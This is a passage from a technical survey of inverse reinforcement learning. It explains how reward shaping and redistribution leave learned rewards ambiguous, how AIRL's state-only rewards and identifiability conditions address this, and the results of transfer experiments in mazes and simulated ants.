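AIRL's unrestricted f is an extreme case of this because it learns an advantage, which is a reward shaped with the demonstrator's whole value function. Fu and colleagues describe the failure for deterministic environments, where the action fixes the next state, so a state–action reward can include any shaping. The failure also occurs in random environments, where, as Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, such a reward can include the average potential of the possible next states. One proposed remedy is to let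 the reward depend only on the state, so that it can't vary with the action.

The cancellation in the original environment also requires the agent to stay in Y and keep receiving the penalties there. If the episode ended on arrival in Y, b would keep its 9 and score higher than a even in the original environment, so Skalse and colleagues require terminal states to have a potential of zero.

### What else demonstrations leave open

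Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every endless trajectory, so it doesn't change the agent's choices. This is equivalent to shaping with the same potential in every state. When the agent can end an episode, however, the constant matters because a positive c encourages it to delay finishing and a negative c encourages it to finish sooner.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't affect an optimal policy either, but it does affect a noisy one. The driver who brakes 73% of the time when the soft action-values are 2 and 1 would brake 88% of the time if they were 4 and 2. An observer can therefore recover the scale, but only if they know how noisy the demonstrator is. Otherwise, they can't tell a careless driver with strong preferences from a careful driver with weak ones. Recordings of a strictly optimal driver are even less informative, because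 they show which action is best but not by how much.

Demonstrations also carry no information about states that nobody can reach. A strictly optimal demonstrator leaves many reachable states unvisited too, and the reward in those states can take any value that doesn't make leaving the demonstrated path worthwhile.

A less obvious ambiguity affects rewards that take the next state as an input, R(s, a, s′). Behaviour depends only on an action's average reward over the states it might lead to, so the rewards for those states can change without affecting behaviour as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. Suppose hard braking keeps a car under control 90% of the time and makes it skid 10% of the time, and the true reward is 0 either way. A learned reward of −1 for staying in control and +9 for skidding also averages 0, so demonstrations on that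 road cannot distinguish it from the true reward. On ice, where half of all hard stops end in a skid, the learned reward for braking hard averages +4, while the true reward is still 0.

### What comparisons add

Comparisons between pieces of behaviour can remove much of this ambiguity. The table summarises what Skalse and colleagues prove for unlimited data, assuming the observer knows how noisy the demonstrator or labeller is.

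| Data | Detects shaping? | Detects redistribution? | Fixes the scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | No | No | No |
| Soft-optimal demonstrations | No | No | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Only if start states differ in potential | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the three-state example, a labeller's comparison of one pair of segments is enough to tell the true reward from the recorded one. The segments are one step from S by action a and one step from S by action b. The true reward is 1 for a and 0 for b, while the recorded reward is 1 for a and 9 for b. Comparing whole trajectories wouldn't help, because their totals are 1 and 0 under both rewards.

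Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between segments determine the reward of every possible transition by comparing a single transition with an empty segment, whose total reward is 0. If the labeller prefers the transition with probability P, the Bradley–Terry model gives its reward as log(P / (1 − P)). A probability of 73%, for example, gives a reward of about 1. Real labellers, however, typically compare two segments of equal length, and adding a constant to every reward then leaves the difference between the segments' total rewards unchanged.

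The result also assumes that labellers count only the reward earned within each clip. A labeller who prefers a clip because it ends in a more promising position is also counting the value of its last state, which reintroduces a potential.

A labeller who never makes mistakes provides less information than one who sometimes does. We can infer how much better one segment is than another from how often a noisy labeller prefers it, but from perfect choices we can infer at most their order. Suppose each episode has a single reward, with possible outcomes worth 1, 2 and 3. A certain 2 is better than a gamble with a 40% chance of 3 and a 60% chance of 1, which averages 1.8. If the best outcome is worth 10 instead, the order is the same, but the gamble averages 4.6 and is the better choice. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy data depends heavily on the noise having exactly the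 assumed form.

Nearly all of these sources, including demonstrations, are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, but noiseless comparisons generally are not. Combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each can rule out reward functions that the other can't. Most sources leave similar ambiguity within one environment, so adding demonstrations from several environments is more promising than adding another source from the same one.

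### New dynamics and new discount factors

Skalse and Abate asked whether a reward inferred from demonstrations is guaranteed to have the right optimal policies in a different environment. They considered the three standard models of a demonstrator: strictly optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the ordinary optimal action-value and β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses high-value actions. Under all three models, the guarantee holds if only the agent's starting point changes, provided the original data covered every state. None of the models gives this guarantee for arbitrary new dynamics or for a new discount factor.

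When the dynamics change, the ambiguity comes from redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any choice of numbers for the states and actions whose outcomes have changed, some reward fits the demonstrations perfectly and has those numbers as its averages in the new environment. In the car example, a reward that fits the demonstrations equally well could give −400 for hard braking on ice instead of +4.

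Shaping makes a learned reward sensitive to the discount factor, because the potentials cancel only if the new agent discounts at the rate built into the reward. In the three-state example, a new agent trained in the same environment with γ = 0.88 instead of 0.9 chooses b. Action a still earns 1, while b earns 9 and then loses 0.88 + 0.88² + …, about 7.33, for a total of 1.67. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, and it is awkward in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

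This result concerns guarantees and requires the optimal policies to be exactly the same. Skalse and Abate expect a small change in dynamics or discount to have a small effect, though they don't analyse that case. The three-state example suggests that what counts as "small" depends on how large the potential is compared with the true reward. A learning algorithm also returns only one of the many rewards that fit the behaviour, and it might be a good one. For instance, if the true reward is probably zero almost everywhere, an algorithm biased towards such rewards may rule out the harmful alternatives. Experiments can therefore succeed where the theorem gives no guarantee, but their success depends on the algorithm's bias as well as on the data.

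### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All of these results assume a demonstrator who behaves exactly as the model predicts. People don't, and Skalse and Abate worked out which departures are harmless. An algorithm that assumes strict optimality tolerates no departures. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds a reward with the right optimal policies, whatever the error rates, as long as the demonstrator has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. The soft-optimal model tolerates more than strict optimality but less than Boltzmann rationality. Getting the whole ranking of policies right, not just the best ones, requires the Boltzmann or soft-optimal model to be correct about everything except the amount of noise.

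Algorithms that infer rewards from behaviour can tolerate occasional mistakes, but not habitual ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they misjudged the time. If this keeps happening, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the student wanted to finish late. An algorithm that wrongly attributes the lateness to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on this could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

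A known bias can even make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two possible rewards near a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer can infer the preference from this choice, but only if they know the person is an optimist.

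### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know the demonstrator's biases. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and irrationality. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Every reward fits this policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. So whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the agent's shortfall at least half as bad as the worst possible.

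Shaping can be narrowed down by watching an optimal demonstrator in more environments. This ambiguity can survive that. Among the pairs that always fit are:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does and 0 otherwise
- a planner that seeks the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

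The second pair's reward resembles what unrestricted AIRL learns: a score for acting like the demonstrator.

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so any pair that fits is also a program for the behaviour. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone, and the three pairs above add only a line or two to that program. A realistic account of a person has to add much more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine.

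That last step is an informed conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a realistic account. The argument also needs a programming language that doesn't favour one answer. But the reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture. If the true reward is negated and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is the same and the program is about the same length. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who wants something from one who hates it but consistently acts to get it.

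Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some such assumptions.

Shah and colleagues accept the impossibility result and test how little one has to assume. They use a neural network as the planner and learn it together with the rewards. They always assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, which they implement by using one network for all of them. This doesn't exclude the reversed pair, so they add one of two further assumptions:

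- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts to the demonstrator while the rewards are being learned.
- The observer already knows the reward in some tasks. The network learns the demonstrator's biases from those tasks, and the researchers then freeze it and infer the rewards in the others.

The tests used 8,000 demonstrations at a time on small grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The twelve simulated demonstrators included short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident and impulsive ones, with and without random noise. Each score is the share of the highest possible true reward that an optimal planner earned when planning with the inferred reward, averaged over all twelve demonstrators.

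| How the planner network was trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| To imitate an optimal agent, then fixed | 67.0% |
| To imitate a Boltzmann-rational agent, then fixed | 79.7% |
| On the demonstrator, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| On the demonstrator, using tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| On the demonstrator, with neither further assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result in practice. The same planner and reward predicted behaviour best. On grids with rearranged walls, they correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Correctly predicting what someone will do, even in a new layout, is therefore poor evidence of having learned what they want.

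Learning the biases helped, but the network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning algorithm recovered a reward worth 98% of the maximum, while the learned planners' rewards were worth about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results are less one-sided, because the exact planner averaged only 72% over all twelve demonstrators and scored below 10% on two of the noisy ones. All the demonstrators were simulated, and Shah later told Filan in a podcast interview that success on these grids depended mostly on finding the single best square.

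In the same interview, Shah largely accepted the case for the Boltzmann model, which he had set out to replace. He said a useful model has to give every action a reasonable probability and rank better actions higher, which is close to the condition Skalse and Abate identified. He added that the Boltzmann model would still interpret systematic errors as preferences.

Knowing some rewards in advance is the stronger solution to this ambiguity, but someone has to determine what those rewards are. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning as one and so should be worth twice as much. That holds if expected utility is the right account of what people want, which is a normative assumption.

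## Rewards that depend only on the state

A reward that depends only on the state assigns one value to state S in the three-state example, so it can't include a shaping term that differs between actions a and b. Fu and colleagues use this restriction in the full version of AIRL. The network they keep for reuse takes only the state as input, and a second network accounts for the shaping.

### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

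The adversarial training loop stays the same, but the learned function f now has two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward and h acts as a potential. AIRL trains both together as parts of the discriminator. Afterwards, g is used to train the new agent and h is discarded. AIRL needs h during training because f has to match the expert's soft advantage, which differs between actions. Since g depends only on the state, that difference has to come from h(s′), which varies because different actions lead to different next states.

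Suppose that the dynamics are deterministic and that the true reward r also depends only on the state. The expert's advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the expert's soft value function. At convergence f equals this advantage, so for every possible move from s to s′

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Write e(s) for the error h(s) − V(s). Rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) − e(s) = −γe(s′)

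The left side depends only on s, so e must have the same value at every state that the agent can reach from s in one step. If enough states share a predecessor in this way, e equals one constant c everywhere, and the equation gives

h(s) = V(s) + c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c

So g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant. Adding a constant to a reward is harmless unless the new agent can choose when an episode ends.

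The proof doesn't extend to random dynamics, because f would have to equal log π_E(a | s) for every possible next state, but γh(s′) changes with the next state. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f in that case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

### The conditions for a disentangled reward

Fu and colleagues prove two theorems about disentangled rewards, meaning rewards whose optimal policy stays correct when the dynamics change. Both theorems assume that the true reward depends only on the state. The first is that a learned state-only reward is disentangled under all dynamics if it produces the optimal policy in the training environment and that environment is "decomposable".

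Decomposability requires every state in an environment to be linked to every other through shared predecessors. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

This fails for a robot that must move one square up, down, left or right at every step on a chequered floor. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no chain of links joins the two colours. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 10 from that of every black one doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because a step on white followed by a step on black adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. But a new robot that can stand still would collect the extra 9 at every step by stopping on any white square, even if its goal is a black one. If the first robot had also been able to stand still, each square would have led both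 to itself and to squares of the other colour, which would have linked the two colours and prevented the problem.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes the general form of this failure and also identifies a gap in the first theorem. The original condition doesn't specify the role of actions. In an environment with only one action and random outcomes, every state might lead to every other, so all the states are linked, yet an observer learns nothing about the reward because the agent never makes a choice. The proof requires all the states that can follow s to have the same potential, but when outcomes are random, only the *average* potential of the next state has to be the same for every action.

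Cao and colleagues prove that, for a soft-optimal demonstrator, the exact condition is that a potential must be constant if, in every state, its average after one step is the same for all actions. They also give a simpler test, decomposability, which is necessary and sufficient if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has at least as many actions as possible next states and no action's outcome probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'.

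In their second theorem, Fu and colleagues prove conversely that a learned reward that is disentangled under all dynamics must depend only on the state. For rewards that take a state and an action, this follows from considering dynamics under which every action has the same effect. The true reward then gives the agent no reason to prefer any action, but a reward that varies with the action does.

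As stated, the theorem also covers rewards that take the next state as an input. It is too strong for those rewards, because shaping computed from the actual transition does not change the best policy under any dynamics. AIRL's f is g plus a shaping term, so a new agent could train on f instead of g without changing which policy is best, provided that h(s′) is computed from the state the agent actually reached.

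### The first transfer tests

Fu and colleagues began with small environments with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for acting in one state and 0 elsewhere. State-only AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. They then drew new transition probabilities, and an agent trained on the learned reward did as well as one trained on the true reward. When the reward also took the action as input, AIRL learned a shaped advantage instead, and an agent trained on it did only slightly better than one acting at random.

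The proof for deterministic dynamics doesn't cover this success. The simpler test doesn't either, because each state had far fewer actions than possible next states. But the exact condition very probably held. Comparing one action with the other three in each of the 16 states gives 48 equations for 16 unknown potentials, which in a random environment is normally enough to rule out every solution except a constant potential.

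In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it had to go round the left side of a wall, and in the test it had to go round the right. Only state-only AIRL produced a reward that consistently led new agents to the goal. The rewards with action inputs encouraged agents to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The third test used the "ant", a simulated four-legged body that earns reward for moving forwards. The researchers learned a reward from a healthy ant, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the simulator multiplies each action by a gear ratio to get the force on a joint. This ratio is 150 for healthy joints and 1 for disabled ones, so commands sent to the disabled legs have almost no effect. The healthy ant runs sideways, whereas the disabled one has to turn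 to face forwards and crawl with its two working legs.

New agents trained on the state-only AIRL reward learned this crawl and scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 for agents trained on the true reward. A policy that GAIL had trained on the healthy ant scored −58.8 when transferred directly to the disabled one. The method that judges whole trajectories scored −43.4 even with a state-only reward, so that restriction was not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues attribute the low score to the method's poor learning on the original task.

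So the state-only reward captured enough of the task for agents to learn a new gait, but they reached only 41% of the score achieved by training on the true reward. In the maze and ant experiments, g was a linear function, and only h was a neural network. A linear g can record little detail about a particular gait, which may have helped the reward transfer. The tests are therefore weaker evidence about large neural rewards than they seem.

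### Attempts to repeat the results

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tests, with their own version of AIRL for rewards that take the action as input. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

| New agent trained on | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 | 432.66 |
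| AIRL, state only | −8.07 | 175.51 |
| AIRL, state and action | −19.28 | 46.12 |

The ant scores are higher than in the original study, but state-only AIRL again reached about 41% of the score from the true reward. Leaving out the action was again an advantage in both tests.

Other researchers had less success. Ni and colleagues ran AIRL on the disabled ant to compare it with f-IRL, but couldn't match the published performance, so they quoted the original figures. *OPIRL* (2021), which introduces a method that needs fewer samples because it reuses old experience, reports that other IRL algorithms failed to produce near-optimal policies when the structure of the environment changed.

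Some later transfer experiments test the policy rather than the reward. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL with options, which are short sub-policies that each have their own state-only reward and run until a learned stopping rule ends them. On an ant with one shortened leg, the version with four options scored 167.1, compared with 134.3 for AIRL and 335.4 for training on the true reward. But *oIRL* moved the trained policies to the new body without retraining them. Options may have made the policies more robust, but the scores don't show whether the rewards were better.

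### The rank condition

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that environments usually meet the condition for recovering the reward, and that AIRL's poor results come from the reinforcement learning algorithms that researchers ran inside it.

Their argument starts like the original proof. The learned reward differs from the true one by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, and this difference is the same whichever action the agent takes. They then average over the expert's actions. This leaves a single matrix P, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that the expert moves from state i to state j in one step. Their condition is

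rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states, I is the identity matrix, and the rank is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows. Each row of P adds up to 1, so a constant potential always solves (P − I)Φ = 0, and the rank can't be higher than |S| − 1. If it reaches that value, constants are the only solutions. The paper concludes that as γ approaches 1, Φ must be constant and g must be right up to a constant.

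In Markov chain terms, the condition means that the expert always ends up in the same closed group of states. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that fails this condition. From a middle state, the expert moves left, moves right or stays, each with probability 1/3, and it never leaves the left or right state after reaching it. The middle state leads to all three states, so the environment is decomposable, but the rank is 1 instead of 2.

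Nobody knows P for a real task, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as random, drawing each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every set of next-state probabilities equally likely. In a large environment, nearly all entries of P are then tiny, and P − I behaves much like −I except in the one direction that corresponds to constant potentials. The paper proves this using singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. P − I has rank |S| − 1 if exactly one of its singular values is zero. With high probability, one is zero and all the others lie within about |S|^(−1/4) of 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern.

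This model of an environment ignores distance by letting the agent jump from any state to any other in one step. A car or an ant can reach only nearby positions, so nearly every entry in every row is zero. The proof allows for obstacles, but only around a small number of states. In simulations of a maze with wider barriers, the singular values moved further from 1.

A more serious problem is that averaging over the actions removes the information that determines the reward. For example, if two actions have identical effects in the training environment and any state can follow any other, the rank condition holds, but every state-only reward fits the expert's behaviour. Most of these rewards will give the wrong policy in a new environment where the two actions differ.

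The rank condition can also fail when the reward is identifiable. In the example with the middle state, suppose that each of the three destinations has its own action that leads there with certainty. The potential must then be equal at all three, so the observer can recover the reward. The rank condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary, although the paper presents it as both. The condition of Cao and colleagues, which compares the actions, gives the right answer in both cases.

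### PPO for the reward, SAC for the new agent

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues recommend using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the agent inside AIRL and SAC to train the new agent on the finished reward. This recommendation doesn't depend on the rank argument. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from the current policy's recent experience. SAC is off-policy and also learns from stored experience, so it needs fewer samples.

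The paper compares all four combinations of the two algorithms in five transfers, with five random seeds each. Three transfers were between mazes with different walls. The other two were from the healthy ant to the disabled one and to one with legs twice as long. In the paper's learning curves, PPO followed by SAC came close to the performance of SAC trained on the true reward in all five transfers. Agents trained on rewards learned with SAC inside AIRL performed poorly, whichever algorithm they used. PPO for both stages did well in the simplest maze transfer but was clearly worse than PPO followed by SAC overall.

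The result also doesn't seem to depend on stopping training at a lucky moment. The earlier *Rethinking* paper tested six versions of the reward saved late in training, and new agents trained with each one did consistently well.

On the disabled ant, this is much better than the 41% in the two earlier studies. Fu and colleagues used TRPO, an on-policy algorithm similar to PPO, for both stages, so their learned reward may have described the task better than their new agents' scores suggested. However, the published algorithm gives the new agent the full discriminator reward, log D − log(1 − D), instead of g alone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the state-only part.

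The explanations for the pattern are weaker than the results. The *Rethinking* paper attributes the pattern to SAC's entropy bonus and derives an extra term in the learned reward that depends on the expert's policy. But the derivation applies the bonus only to the learned reward. If the bonus also applies to the true reward, as in the original AIRL proof, the extra term disappears. The later paper instead attributes the pattern to noise from reweighting old data to match the current policy, but standard SAC doesn't do this reweighting. SAC may still harm the reward in some other way.

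### What a state-only reward leaves out

All of these guarantees assume that the true reward depends only on the state. This is false in the three-state example, where the true reward is 1 for taking action a in S. A state-only reward for being in the destination, X, can explain the same behaviour. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1/9 for every step in X gives a discounted total of exactly 1 from the start, so the demonstrator would act in the same way. After the swap, however, action b leads to X, so a new agent trained on the state-only reward takes b, although a is still the right action. AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards protects against learning a reward that encodes the old dynamics, but it does so by ruling out the possibility that the demonstrator cared about the action itself.

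Actions often do matter, both for people and for robots. Qureshi and colleagues point out that rewards for walking and running usually include a penalty for large forces, which g can't represent. In their tests, ants trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. The researchers attribute the disabled ant's low score to this. Bans on actions raise the same difficulty. A reward based only on the positions and speeds of the cars can't discourage a driver from sounding the horn at night if the horn changes neither.

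The restriction can also make it harder to imitate the expert in the original environment. In the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, AIRL's score on Half-Cheetah fell from 1839.8 with an unrestricted f to 891.9 with a state-only reward. In the tests by Qureshi and colleagues, it fell from 1826.26 to 121.10.

Cao and colleagues show how to check whether any state-only reward could explain a soft-optimal demonstrator. Each alternative action in each state gives one equation, and each state has one unknown value. With many actions there are far more equations than unknowns, so the equations will usually have no solution if the demonstrator's reward penalises some actions. The check requires knowing the dynamics and the demonstrator's action probabilities. When no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the values that come closest to solving the equations, which gives a reward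 that depends on the action as little as possible.

Adding the last action to the state lets g penalise that action one step later, but it often brings the ambiguity back. On a line of numbered squares, "on square 5 after moving right" and "on square 3 after moving left" can each follow only square 4. Those two states are linked only to each other, so the environment is no longer decomposable and the learned reward can again include shaping.

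In empowerment-regularised AIRL (EAIRL), Qureshi and colleagues instead let the reward depend on the action. They replace the free potential h with an estimate of empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what happens next. To estimate it, they use a separate network that learns to predict the action from the states before and after it. They also train the policy to reach states with high empowerment, which is meant to stop it settling too early on a narrow copy of the demonstrations.

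New agents trained on EAIRL's reward scored 348.43 on the disabled ant, about 81% of the score with the true reward and twice the score with state-only AIRL. In the maze they scored −7.01, slightly better than state-only AIRL's −8.07. No theorem explains this success. If f still matches the expert's advantage at convergence, the learned reward contains a shaping term equal to the difference between the value function and empowerment, and nothing in the method makes that difference constant. The reward could therefore still depend on the dynamics of the original environment, though this did little harm in these two tests.

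## Learning one reward from demonstrations in several environments

Demonstrations in a second environment can remove the ambiguity that shaping creates, without requiring a reward that is independent of the agent's actions. In the three-state example, the true reward and the recorded one lead to the same behaviour until the two actions swap destinations. After the swap, a soft-optimal demonstrator with the true reward still picks action a about 73% of the time, whereas one with the recorded reward would pick action b almost every time. An observer who sees demonstrations from both environments can therefore rule out the recorded reward.

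Most other shaping terms fail in the same way, because stored numbers that cancel under the first dynamics usually don't cancel under the second.

### Solving for the reward

Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy π in one environment are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here v can be any function of the state, and it turns out to be the demonstrator's soft value function under that reward. One environment therefore leaves one unknown number per state. If the same reward produced policy π₁ in one environment and π₂ in another, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action:

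log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

With 100 states and 4 actions, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns, which is enough only if the equations are sufficiently different from one another. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if adding constants is the only way to change v₁ and v₂ without violating the equations.

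Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. For each action, write the block

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

and stack the blocks for all the actions into one tall matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix is 2|S| − 1. A third environment adds another |S| unknowns and raises the required rank to 3|S| − 1. Unlike the rank condition of Zhang and colleagues, this one keeps the actions separate.

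In the three-state example, the rank should be 5, but it is 4. The two environments force X and Y to have the same potential, which eliminates the recorded reward. But the agent never returns to S in either environment, so the demonstrations don't show whether both actions in S earn an extra bonus. The bonus would matter in a new environment where the agent could stay in S and collect it repeatedly.

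Rolland and colleagues tested 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. They also recovered an action-dependent reward on a grid of 100 squares from two experts, whose moves were random 40% and 20% of the time. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they discount later rewards at different rates. The condition is then the same as the one for recovering a state-only reward from a single expert.

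However, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward fully if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. The weather is an example for a driver. A bonus for every rainy moment adds the same amount to her return whatever she does, so we can't infer it from her driving. The bonus is also harmless to a new agent if that agent can't change the weather either.

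A learned reward can therefore be reused without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the demonstrations from two environments gives the optimal policy in a third if and only if demonstrations in the third would add no information about the reward. They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states, where the wind's direction is part of the state but the agent can't affect it. After four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, further experts added no information about the reward. The recovered reward differed from the true one, but training on it under a new distribution of winds still produced an optimal policy.

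Prior knowledge about the reward also helps identify it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two experts gave a rank of 552, well below the required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the same two experts were enough to determine it exactly.

### From a rank to an angle

These results assume that the observer knows every demonstrator's exact action probabilities. With finitely many demonstrations, the observer only has estimates, and a matrix can have the required rank while being very close to one that doesn't. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how large the resulting errors can be.

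Their example has one good state, with a true reward of 1, and one bad state, with a reward of 0. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is tiny, actions barely affect the next state in either environment, so the demonstrators act almost at random and the negated reward explains their behaviour almost as well as the true one. In a new environment where agents can choose to stay in the good state or leave it, an agent trained on the negated reward tends to leave.

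Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore allow a margin of error. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward comes within ε of the best possible return. Both returns use the true reward and include the entropy bonus. A disentangled reward is ε-transferable with ε equal to zero.

They also replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. Each reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for every state–action pair. The shaping terms v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for one environment form a subspace, and demonstrations in that environment can't determine the reward's position along it. Demonstrations in two environments leave the reward undetermined only along directions that lie in both subspaces, and the rank condition holds if the subspaces share only the constant reward functions.

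Since both subspaces contain the constants, the smallest angle between them is always zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use the second principal angle, θ₂, which is the smallest angle once the constants are set aside. If θ₂ is small, some non-constant shaping term for the first environment is nearly a shaping term for the second. An error of that form in the learned reward hardly affects behaviour in either environment, so a learning algorithm can easily make it.

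Their main guarantee covers a learned reward under which each of two demonstrators is within ε̂ of optimal. Such a reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

The positive numbers η and σ depend on the problem and on the form of the entropy bonus. Reducing θ₂ from 60° to 6° makes the bound about 90 times worse. This is because each environment confines the learned reward to a narrow strip around the true reward, and two strips that cross at a small angle overlap over a long distance.

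The guarantee shows what makes a pair of environments useful, but it is too loose to determine how many demonstrations to collect. With the usual entropy bonus, four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound includes a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that it describes the worst case. In their experiment, two experts crossed a grid with winds from different directions. Stronger winds made θ₂ larger, and the learned rewards worked better both under a new wind and on a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than in the original grid.

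A second theorem bounds the loss when a reward learned in only one environment is used after a small change in dynamics, a case Skalse and Abate expected to be mild but didn't analyse. The bound grows with the square of the sine of the *largest* angle between the old and new subspaces, and with the square of the distance between the most different rewards the learner considers possible. So a small change in dynamics is safe only if the learner has already excluded rewards with very large potentials.

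### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Moving the walls in a simulated maze is easy, but an expert's time is expensive, so it makes sense to choose environments where the expert's demonstrations will be most informative. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this by looking for the environment where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst.

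The method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the smallest expected loss under this distribution. The expert then gives a demonstration in the environment where that loss is largest. In one example, a maze has three goal squares and some lava squares, and the expert walks to the nearest goal. Repeated demonstrations in one maze would reveal only that goal. Demonstrations in three mazes chosen by the method revealed all the goals and most of the lava.

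Kleine Buening and colleagues also combine the approach with AIRL for larger problems. But they give no bound on how many demonstrations it needs, and choosing each environment requires solving many reinforcement learning problems. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses both issues. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature, which sets how random the expert's choices are. The learner has a fixed list of dynamics and must find the weights, θ.

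1. Warm-up: ask for demonstrations under each of the dynamics in turn, and repeat the cycle until the estimate of θ is reliable.
2. Work out a confidence region, which contains the true θ with high probability. It is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where the demonstrations have provided a lot of information and wide where they have provided little.
3. For each of the available dynamics, estimate the information gain: how much a new demonstration would reveal in the directions where the region is still wide.
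4. Ask for demonstrations under the dynamics with the largest gain, update θ, and return to step 2.

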